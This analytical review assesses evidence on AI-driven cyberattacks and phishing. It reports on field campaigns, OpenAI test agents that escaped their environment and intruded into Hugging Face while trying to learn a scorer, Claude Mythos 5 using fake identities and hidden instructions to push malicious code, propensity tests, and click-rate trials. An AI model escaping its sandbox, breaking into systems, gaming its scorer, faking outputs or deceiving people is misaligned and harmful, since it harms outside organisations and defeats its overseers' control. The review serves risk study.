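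AI also shortens the time companies have to install updates. In late August, attackers were exploiting two flaws in PaperCut's print-management servers. According to Riley, security researchers using language models had working exploits within a day of the flaws becoming public. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably relied on AI-written exploits hit hundreds of organisations. In one, the attackers went from their first foothold to control of the Windows domain within minutes. If Tarn Valley installs updates once a month, it could remain exposed for weeks after such attacks begin.

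Google's previous tracker, from September 2026, reported no fully autonomous attack pipelines in use against real targets. It did include a financially motivated attacker who used an AI coding chatbot and a set of prepared agent instructions to plan, build and run a mass credential theft in less than six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. CyberInsider dates that intrusion to the second quarter of the year. The six hours do not cover the whole attack, because the attacker ran the operation from cloud systems they had already compromised at another organisation.

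Attackers who target a particular organisation can't move on to another when their exploit fails. In the reported cases of this kind, the AI either had less autonomy or carried out fewer stages. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026), from the security company Hunt.io, describes an agent that was mapping the ministry's network on its own in July. The attackers' server also held exploits and stolen passwords, but the report attributes only reconnaissance to the unattended agent. The attacker who breached nine Mexican government agencies did reach tax records and patient files, but CSIS observes that one person directed every stage. This is compatible with Check Point's *AI Attacks Are No Longer Experimental*, which calls AI the "operational core" of that campaign.

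| Case | Target | Reported human role | Furthest stage reported | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | About 30 chosen organisations | Approved moves between stages | Data theft | A "handful" of intrusions |
| Thai finance ministry | One chosen organisation | None while the agent mapped the network | Reconnaissance by the agent | Not established |
| exploit_agent | Sites running vulnerable web applications | None in finding and exploiting flaws | Data theft, possibly by other means | No number published |
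| ARTEX cryptocurrency campaign | 292 objectives, mostly opportunistic | Set the objectives | Break-ins | 230 findings, no money |
| Bissa scanner | Millions of systems | Sorted victims and checked data | Data theft | Over 900 exploits |
| JadePuffer | One exposed server | No direct control | Extortion demand | One intrusion |

None of these attacks reached its objective against a chosen, well-defended organisation without human involvement after launch. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Zero Energy suggest that the best models could carry out much of such an attack from inside a network. But the ARTEX operators mostly used cheaper models, and a careful attacker with a stronger model might not have been caught.

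Human approval also remains common among criminals. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes attackers who still used human-approved AI workflows a year after GTG-1002, against an estimated 62 organisations. Cisco Talos' *UAT-10147 Chinese-speaking adversary integrates agentic AI into post-compromise operations* likewise calls the operation it describes "semi-autonomous", although the attacker had a list of about 170,000 web addresses to work through.

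In the best-documented cases, attackers mainly deceived machines rather than people. MITRE's entry for GTG-1002 includes no phishing, and exploit_agent attacks software. In February 2026, Google described groups using AI to research their targets and to write phishing messages that build rapport with the victim. Its November tracker describes a platform designed to run more than 100,000 social media accounts, but its purpose was political influence. These cases show attackers automating parts of a deception, but they are not evidence that a model has researched an employee at a company like Tarn Valley, won that person's trust, obtained a password from them and used it to reach a database.

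### What reports from the field can measure

Anthropic found GTG-1002 by monitoring its own service, but exploit_agent, the ten ARTEX databases, the Bissa scanner, the Thai operation and the Talos target list were all found on servers their operators had left open. In the Mexican case, investigators learned what had happened only after recovering material from the attacker's servers.

Google's finding that autonomous attacks are noisy describes only the attacks that investigators caught. Attackers who leave a server open to the internet probably also make little effort to hide their agents, and an agent that left few traces would be less likely to appear in Google's data. The finding may still hold for most attacks, but these data can't show that.

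Failures are a separate problem. Suppose that a fraction p of attacks succeed, and that investigators detect a fraction s of the successes and a fraction f of the failures. The success rate among detected attacks is then

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

If 5% of attacks succeed, and investigators detect half of the successes but only one in twenty failures, about 34% of the attacks they see will be successful. Detected attacks could also understate the success rate, since a clumsy failure may set off more alarms than a quiet success. Without separate estimates of the detection rates for successes and failures, s and f, we can't infer much from a count of reported breaches about how often AI attacks succeed.

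An attacker's own server is a better source in this respect because it may also record failures. Server records allowed Check Point to report a campaign that earned nothing, and The DFIR Report to compare 900 exploits with millions of scans. These findings are the closest thing to success rates in the field evidence, but they come from a small and probably careless group of operators. The ten exposed databases make up less than 1% of the ARTEX systems that Check Point found.

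AI developers can see failed attempts as well, but only those made with their own models. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems*, also from Hunt.io, describes a scaffold that could switch between Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek without changing the task. If an attacker switched from Claude to another model partway through a campaign, Anthropic might see the reconnaissance but not the break-in.

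The companies that publish these findings also have a commercial interest in them. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) announces the threat and promotes the company's AI defence product on the same page. Anthropic argues that the abilities GTG-1002 misused make Claude crucial for defence. This commercial interest is more reason to distrust the companies' slogans than their observations. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, was fairly restrained about the attacks, saying that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale.

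## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is better documented than GTG-1002 and exploit_agent, which are known only from one company's logs or from files an attacker left exposed. In the Hugging Face case, both the victim and the company running the attacking agents kept records and published their findings. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system had driven "end to end", but Hugging Face did not yet know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. OpenAI had given them a hacking test, and nobody there had told them to attack Hugging Face.

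### The test and the models

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to use a specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability, so it switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests from customers. According to the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published on 26 August, two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar size. The research model, which OpenAI did not intend to release, carried out most of the intrusion. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

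The safety research groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises examining the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board, where they shared more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many were stuck on their tasks. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those are probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. On 8 July, agents left their test environment and reached the public internet.

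OpenAI says the agents broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to their tasks, but METR found that they mainly wanted to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. An AI system classified the agents and METR did not check the results closely, but the agents' situation supports METR's account. They had already worked out how to produce the correct strings, but they believed the scorer would reject a string obtained without the specified flaw. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the agents could have passed without breaking into Hugging Face.

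### The stages of the intrusion

| Time (UTC) | Stage | What the agents achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 9–10 July | Choice of target, reconnaissance | Inferred that Hugging Face might hold useful material and found 14 working user credentials that were publicly exposed |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Initial access | Made a production server disclose secrets |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Initial access | Ran their own commands on a production server |
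| By early 12 July | Privilege escalation, lateral movement | Gained administrator-level access to several clusters of machines |
| 12–13 July | Data theft | Copied private data and source code |

The agents entered through previously unknown flaws in how Hugging Face processed user-uploaded datasets. They eventually ran code on 41 production servers. They downloaded four private code repositories and part of the company's private data, and collected credentials for its databases, internal messaging and private network. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

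About 30 hours passed between the discovery of the user credentials and the first command on a Hugging Face server. The agents then spread to several clusters in less than 13 hours. The first machine was also the hardest for Kimi K3 on RangeFactory, but the times here are not a reliable measure of difficulty because hundreds more agents joined during 11 July.

*A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* reconstructs about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, including the preparation and roughly two and a half days inside the company's systems.

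The agents made little attempt to deceive people. One considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked for consent on the message board, where another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering. Agents did propose a change to Hugging Face's code with misleading descriptions, but nobody merged it. The incident is therefore strong evidence about attacks on machines but almost no evidence about whether a model could persuade a payroll clerk to reveal a password.

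OpenAI's technical report states that the agents "successfully completed" their objectives, but OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the effort did nothing for their test scores. The agents got the access and data they were after, though these were useless for their underlying aim. A criminal would have wanted the source code and credentials for their own sake, so the intrusion was complete by the usual standard.

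### Detection and response

Hugging Face detected the attack with a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company cut off the agents on 13 July, closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

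The attack had already weakened by the time Hugging Face shut the agents out. A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment at around 01:30 on 12 July. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts 7,677 actions by the agents on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. The incident therefore does not show whether Hugging Face could have stopped the attack at full strength.

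OpenAI discovered the intrusion much later than Hugging Face did. In late May, an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, on-call staff traced suspicious network scanning to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. The alert that led OpenAI to discover the intrusion came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut off access. It concerned agents that were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. Those agents gained administrator control of a cluster, which OpenAI then had to rebuild along with its database and storage.

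On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in its own response to the intrusion, and it had also found the address of an OpenAI server during its investigation. The two companies' separate records match, which is a better check than exists for GTG-1002.

The evidence on the agents' motives and coordination is weaker. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Agents deliberately faked outputs in at least 96 transcripts, though the cases METR found were small, obvious tests.

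### Activity on Hugging Face since May

OpenAI's agents had been using Hugging Face without permission for about two months before the break-in. OpenAI's technical report records that on 13 May an agent in a training run used a publicly exposed Hugging Face user credential to look for a missing file. On 26 May, agents found six more credentials and created a repository. They also set up small applications on Hugging Face's hosting service to relay their internet traffic.

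In May, these agents misused other people's accounts, but OpenAI does not report that they entered Hugging Face's internal systems. They were working on an unrelated research task, and OpenAI has no evidence of a link to the July intrusion. This account relies on OpenAI's own logs because METR's investigation did not cover May. If it is right, the May activity shows that agents repeatedly turned to the same outside company when they lacked something, but not that they ran a two-month campaign ending in the break-in.

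### What people supplied

No human chose Hugging Face as the target or steered the agents once the test had begun. When agents needed approval for a risky step, they asked other agents. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The attack showed the highest of the four degrees of autonomy, and nobody had told the agents to carry it out.

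People nevertheless helped the agents a great deal without meaning to. OpenAI provided the models, the computing power and tasks that rewarded hacking, and it had switched off the safeguards. Hugging Face users had left working credentials in public. OpenAI also restarted the tests on 7 July, after cleaning up an earlier compromise by agents but before its incident team understood that the agents had been communicating.

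The target was a working company with security staff and automated monitoring. OpenAI calls the systems its agents attacked "hardened", but outsiders can't easily judge that. Hugging Face has to process files from strangers, which gives an attacker more openings than Tarn Valley's ordering website would. The agents first obtained secrets from the servers on a Saturday morning, and Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. That suggests its weekend cover was inadequate, and Tarn Valley's probably is too.

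A success rate can't be calculated because OpenAI mentions various failed attacks but does not count them. The 700 agents also can't be treated as 700 separate attempts, because they passed discoveries to each other and one agent's success opened the way for the rest. The cost is unknown too, because OpenAI withheld details of the agents' budgets. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credit just to analyse the records.

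### How far the result applies to other attackers

The incident is the clearest case so far of AI agents completing an intrusion into a real organisation. They found previously unknown flaws in live systems where nobody had planted a route, and went from choosing the target to taking its data. They were also looking for something they had inferred Hugging Face in particular might have, so they could not switch to an easier target, as exploit_agent can.

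The break-in may be weak evidence about ordinary criminals, who have neither tens of thousands of agents nor an unreleased model.

The objection about computing power is the weaker one. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never found the message board. METR's figures suggest that only about a hundred of those that did were working on Hugging Face when one of them found the first flaw. That agent had found working credentials the day before, and a second agent was the first to run commands on a server. Hundreds more joined after the first flaw was known.

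The number of agents could still have mattered, because it is easy to pick out the successful agent afterwards. If each of 100 agents had an independent 3% chance of finding the flaw, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time, while a single agent would fail 97% of the time. But a serious criminal group could afford 100 agents. They would cost about $17,000 at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy. This is only a rough estimate, because the agents in the incident may have used far more computing power than those runs.

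The objection about the model was stronger in July. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model available to customers, played a small part. One of its agents reproduced an attack that the research model had already developed and ran code on another server, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to go further. Other GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied small amounts of private data. These results do not show that GPT-5.6 Sol could have found the way in on its own, and it later failed every run on Zero Energy.

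Since then, OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which both solved Zero Energy, so the fact that a model was unreleased in July no longer gives much reassurance that attackers lack access to comparable skill. Safeguards are now the main difference between OpenAI's test and an ordinary attacker's situation. METR thinks the filters OpenAI had switched off would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions. An attacker would have to get past such filters or use an open-weight model. If the best open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind, as AISI estimated, they will match GPT-5.6 Sol in the winter of 2026–27 at the earliest, and the research model some time later.

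OpenAI also reports that its models can be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This result matters for preventing another accident, but it measures the models' propensity to compromise infrastructure and offers little protection against someone who instructs a model to attack.

In one respect, the incident may understate what a deliberate attacker could do. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious. Some agents refused to take part, and one that held a credential that could delete Hugging Face's servers decided not to use it that way, although an extortionist with the same access would have had every reason to delete them.

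## The test agent that pressured a software maintainer

In late July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project while working on one of AISI's hacking tests. It then used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes go into the software, to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI caught the agent less than two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems. The agents in that intrusion made almost no attempt to deceive people.

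### From the wrong target to a public denial

AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. It had switched off the developers' filters and given the agents open internet access, as was normal in its cyber tests at the time. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions outside the scope of the test in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to Mythos 5.

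| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious run, the agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software that the target uses. The attack went wrong at the first stage, when the agent searched the code-hosting site GitHub for words related to the task and chose a project that it seems to have mistaken for part of the test (Willison, 2026, quoting AISI's technical report).

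The agent researched the project's maintainers, opened an account under a false identity and proposed a change that supposedly fixed a crash. It also emailed both maintainers under invented names, sent them files and planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistants they might use. A member of the public became suspicious, ran the code in an isolated environment and warned everyone that it was malware. The agent denied this, edited its earlier activity to look harmless and used a second false account to vouch for the code. It planned to delay the second account's comment so the accounts would not look coordinated. It then used the first account to thank the second for its independent check.

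The timeline of this run covers 34.5 hours. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it believes harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, because vigilant people stopped the agent where no technical barrier would reliably have done so.

The malicious code worked, and the agent briefly had access to the isolated environment while the outsider was testing the code. But the attempt to get a maintainer to trust the code failed. Even success would not have helped the agent with its task, because the project had nothing to do with the test.

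### Capability and propensity

In a capability test, testers give a model a goal and check whether it can reach it. In a propensity test, they give the model an innocent goal and an opportunity to misbehave, then check whether it does. AISI calls propensity testing a "significantly harder scientific problem", partly because the result depends on the situation the testers put the model in.

In the July run, Mythos 5 researched a software maintainer, invented a pretext, made contact and kept to its story after someone challenged it, although nobody had asked it to deceive anyone.

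It is much harder to estimate how often the model would do this. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, with a 95% interval of 10% to 36%. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts and materials. The 21% also covers every kind of unsanctioned action, not only attempts to deceive people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has scanned about 40,000 earlier test transcripts for similar behaviour. A count from those transcripts would give a better estimate of how common it is.

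A model's propensity to attack people without being told to would matter if Tarn Valley's own IT staff asked an agent to test the network and the agent got stuck and attacked the maintainer of a program the company uses, but it matters little when an attacker tells the model to deceive the company's payroll clerk.

Willison finds the behaviour "entirely unsurprising", because AISI had switched off the filters and left internet access open. AISI accepts part of this criticism. It had not told the agents to avoid social engineering, and in several runs it had misconfigured the prompt, so the agent wrongly concluded that the task had no solution within the permitted scope. However, some agents went beyond the scope even when they had the instructions they needed. The set-up made this behaviour possible, but it does not explain why Mythos 5 behaved this way so much more often than the other models.

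### Telling the model that the target is real

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 had often described the people it was targeting as "personas" who were part of the exercise. If it had attacked only because it mistakenly believed this, correcting the belief should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this at AISI by replaying the incident (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

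The researchers summarised the original run up to the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, so that a model could continue from there. They replaced wording that wrongly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person and not an authorised target, and that the agent was on the live internet. The model resumed the task for up to 50 turns. Another AI model simulated the response to each action, so nothing reached the real internet. Separately, the researchers asked Mythos 5 what it thought about the attack.

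With about four of the clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 samples. It usually stopped only when the researchers added a section headed with an order not to attack, and even then it continued in 3 of 25 samples. Preparing an attack counted as continuing, so these samples did not necessarily all end with another message to the maintainer.

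Five other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. For three of the five, including GPT-5.5, this gap between their answers and their actions mostly disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack at all.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning it reached whatever conclusion allowed it to carry on. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all of which supported the idea that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, 90% of Mythos 5's answers cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 said more often that the maintainer was simulated, even though most of the new evidence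 suggested the maintainer was real.

This explanation fits the results, but the researchers had no access to the details of Mythos 5's training and call their evidence for the cause indirect. The bad arguments make an agent harder to supervise, whatever causes them. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's monitor would probably have missed the problem because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

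### The simulations with GPT-6 Astra

The replays all start from one incident. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 different scenarios created earlier, in September, to find out whether the behaviour was more general. In most of them, the agent starts with a hard security challenge, a record of failed attempts and an internet connection it has not been told about. An AI model again simulated everything outside the agent, including the maintainers.

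GPT-6 Astra attempted to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5. In some runs it first made harmless contributions to gain trust or used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Many runs ended early because the agent could not create an account, so a longer test might have produced higher rates.

On the ten scenarios that had provoked GPT-6 Astra most often in early testing, it attempted delivery in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added one sentence to the instructions stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, this fell to 4 of 49. On the same scenarios, it asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. An automatic reply always told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated that as approval.

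In October, Järviniemi and colleagues published results for eight models on the 100 scenarios.

| Model | Runs | Attempted to deliver malicious code | Main reason the model gave for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
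| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

These rates reflect both propensity and capability. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it was blocked, so it might have gone further in an easier scenario. Opus 4.8's rate is probably too low because it ran out of room for its long reasoning in 153 of its 200 runs.

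The newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement. AISI's data can't separate the two explanations, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would produce the same results as a better-trained one.

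GPT-6 Astra's rate, by contrast, may overstate how readily it would attack real targets. In 89% of runs, it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, and a model may attack more freely if it thinks no real people are involved. But some of its evidence was wrong. In one case, it concluded that a string was fake because it had 63 characters instead of 64, when it had 64. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacks broke the rules of the task whether or not the targets were real. Mythos 5's 60% is therefore easier to interpret than the rates of the newer models, at least for hard tasks of this kind with the filters off.

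### How much a single refusal proves

AISI set the task in July and left the agent to work alone. The agent chose the maintainers, wrote to them under invented identities and responded to a public accusation. In the attackers' campaigns of 2025 and 2026, AI had automated parts of a deception. In the July run, the agent combined target research, a pretext, live contact and follow-up in one operation, linked to code that would have given it access to a machine.

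The agent's research was poor, however. It spent more than a day on people unconnected to its target, and the replays suggest that facts alone would not have corrected the mistake. The ARTEX agents that wrongly concluded they had stolen cryptocurrency wasted their operators' effort in a similar way. A person supervising the July run could have quickly corrected the agent's choice of target, so the same model might be more dangerous with a human attacker than it was alone.

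The agent made one attempt and persuaded no maintainer, so its observed success rate is 0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 97.5%. Counting each person it contacted as a separate attempt would add little information, because they were all looking at the same project and could see the same public warning.

The simulations measure how often the agents try to deceive someone, but not how often a person would believe them. They count attempts to deliver malicious code, and whenever a maintainer accepted the code, an AI model was playing the maintainer.

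An open-source project is also an unusually hard place to deceive someone. Maintainers expect changes from strangers and can read the code before accepting it, and anyone else can inspect it and warn others. At Tarn Valley, the payroll clerk would receive a private email with no code to examine, and no outsider would see it and post a warning. The clerk might believe a story that the maintainer rejected, or might ignore the email.

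## Automated spear-phishing tried on people

The maintainer who refused Mythos 5's code was one person in an unusual position. To estimate how often people fall for AI-written messages, researchers have to send them to many people and count how many do. Several groups have done this by email since 2024, with click rates from about 4% to 56%. Much of that variation comes from who received the emails, what they had been told beforehand and how much each message was tailored.

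### One message each for 101 people

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial. Earlier studies, such as *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), which covered about 9,000 university employees, had tested a handful of templates. Heiding and colleagues built a system that, without human help, used GPT-4o to research each person online, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write them an individual email, and sent it. The researchers randomly assigned 101 volunteers to four groups and recorded who opened the link.

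| Message | Clicked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Generic spam | 3 of 26 (12%) | 2% to 30% |
| Written by human experts | 13 of 24 (54%) | 33% to 74% |
| Researched and written by AI | 14 of 26 (54%) | 33% to 73% |
| AI with human review | 14 of 25 (56%) | 35% to 76% |

The AI's messages clearly did better than generic spam. The evidence that they matched human experts' messages is much weaker, because with groups this small the true difference could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, an invitation to join a research project, so the trial compared one good template with 26 individual messages. In 11 of the 24 copies of that email, a formatting error turned much of the text into a link. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 (38%) who received the correct version. That gap may be chance,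 but it makes the experts' 54% click rate an unreliable benchmark.

The automated research produced an accurate and sufficient profile for 88% of targets. For 8%, the profile was of the right person but contained little useful information, and for 4% it was of someone else. The researchers graded these profiles themselves. Participants had given their university and field when they signed up, which made them easier to find, but an attacker starting from Tarn Valley's staff page would know about as much.

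Each email cost about four cents in model fees. Doing the same work by hand took the researchers about 34 minutes per target, although they timed only four targets. Human review of the AI's work took under three minutes. The reviewers corrected the research in 8% of cases and the text in 48%, usually by changing a few words, and the click rate stayed nearly the same. People still supplied the list of targets and the instructions for writing the emails, and building the system took an estimated 260 hours.

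### What the participants knew, and what a click shows

Heiding and colleagues recruited through campus flyers and university mailing lists, offering a $5 gift card or donation. They told participants to expect targeted marketing emails, but not that the emails would imitate phishing or that their clicks would be tracked. An ethics board approved the deception, and the researchers explained it afterwards.

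People who have signed up to receive emails may open them more readily than a busy payroll clerk would. But only 60 of the 101 participants showed any activity after signing up, so some may never have seen the message. Dividing the clicks by 60 would not correct for this, because clicking itself counted as activity.

The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports that participants' ordinary mail filters were on and blocked none of the AI-written emails. However, the researchers had reworded or dropped generic messages that filters blocked in the pilot, because they wanted to measure how people reacted. The 12% is therefore the click rate for generic spam that gets past filters, and the trial can't show how much filters reduce either kind of attack.

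A click shows that someone found a message convincing, or interesting, enough to open a link. Here the link led to a survey, so nobody had to enter a password, and the system never had to answer a reply or use an account it had gained. Tarn Valley's clerk might open a link and then notice that the login page looked wrong. Click rates also leave out people who report a message, although one early report can let IT staff delete it from every other inbox.

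### A larger trial with forewarned staff

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger trial at a German university with 7,741 employees. Given only an email address, their system searched the web for its owner and wrote a message based on what it found. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote messages for 100 people, spending five minutes researching each person and two minutes writing.

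| Message | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 (10.4%) |
| Personalised by a human | 99 | 24 (24.2%) |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 (3.7%) |
| Generic, written by humans | 1,918 | 79 (4.1%) |

The paper gives the first rate as 10.0% of messages sent. The table gives it as a share of messages delivered, as the paper does for the other three rates.

The trial was part of the university's mandatory security training, and staff could not opt out. The staff council and the data protection officers had approved the trial. A briefing a week before the first emails warned staff that simulated phishing was coming, which probably lowered every click rate. The university also exempted the sender from its spam filter, but this probably didn't raise the number of clicks by much, because the filter flagged only one of the 3,949 emails that the researchers exposed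 to it.

Human experts' results also fell, from 54% in the first trial to 24% in the second, so the change of setting probably accounts for a large part of the gap between 54% and 10%. The rest may come from the models. Czybik and colleagues used small open-weight models that ran on a single graphics processor, because they assumed a careful attacker would avoid commercial services. In a small side test, ChatGPT produced better profiles. The human result isn't the best that people could do, since seven minutes is a short time to research a stranger and write to them.

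AI personalisation raised the click rate about 1.8-fold among people with public information online, less than the near-tripling that Czybik and colleagues conclude. Their comparison overstates the effect because most recipients of the generic emails had no public information online, whereas everyone who received a personalised one did. The 1.8-fold figure instead uses the roughly 600 recipients of generic emails who had public information, whose click rates averaged about 5.9% across the subgroups. Even this smaller improvement costs an attacker almost nothing, at roughly three cents per message.

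### Why only 11% of the older volunteers clicked

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025), 12 of 108 older volunteers clicked on an AI-written phishing email. They came from a retirement community and a computer club in California and had agreed to join a study of email behaviour.

The 11% rate is per person, and each person received one to three emails. Per email, the rate was 12 of 268, or 4.5%, which is close to the 4% for generic messages at the German university. The most likely reason is that these emails were also generic. The models wrote templates for older people in general, and the study describes no research on individual recipients. Heiding and Lermen add that receiving several messages within a few days may have made the volunteers more cautious.

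The result therefore doesn't show that older people are harder to deceive than students, or that AI-written phishing became less effective after 2024. It also can't be used to rank the models. People clicked on 8 of the 91 emails from Meta's model and none of the 40 from DeepSeek, but both results are compatible with a true click rate of 8%.

### Whether more personal detail helps

*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 180 American workers about how likely they would be to click on phishing emails with different amounts of personal detail. The emails were written by AI, and the workers knew they were simulated phishing. The simplest emails mentioned only the person's employer. The second level added their name and job title, the third their responsibilities, and the fourth a colleague and a shared project. On average, each added level raised the odds of a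 participant saying they would click by 28%, so the odds roughly doubled from the first level to the fourth.

Participants became more suspicious when details were wrong, vague or out of place. They had supplied the information themselves, which avoided the errors that automated research would introduce. Stated intentions are also weaker evidence than actual clicks.

In the German trial, by contrast, only 6.3% of employees with the most public information about them clicked on the personalised message, compared with 12% to 13% of those with little or moderate information. Czybik and colleagues found that the model paraphrased more and used fewer specific facts when a profile was long. That may be a weakness of small models. People with a large public presence may also be warier of strangers' emails, although they clicked on generic messages only slightly less often than others.

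*Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a Utrecht University thesis, reports on a simulation at a professional services firm that measured whether staff clicked and whether they completed the requested action. Staff did both more often with AI-personalised emails than with the firm's earlier generic ones, but this comparison is weak because the topics and timing may also have differed. Messages tailored to the organisation led to more completed actions than messages tailored to the individual. That comparison is fairer, and it suggests that a message about Tarn Valley's usual invoices could work as well as one that mentions the clerk's hobbies.

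None of these trials used a model released after 2025, so they may understate what the models of late 2026 can do.

### From clicks to compromised accounts

Suppose an attacker sends messages to N people. If filters block a fraction b of them, a fraction c of the recipients click, and a fraction e of those who click enter a working password, the expected number of compromised accounts is

N × (1 − b) × c × e

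The table applies this to 1,000 targets, using click rates of 10% and 54%. The filtering and password rates are assumptions, as is the lack of a second login step after the password.

| Assumed share blocked | Assumed share of clickers who enter a password | Accounts at a 10% click rate | Accounts at a 54% click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20 | 108 |
| 50% | 20% | 10 | 54 |
| 97% | 20% | 0.6 | 3.2 |
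| 50% | 2.35% | 1.2 | 6.3 |

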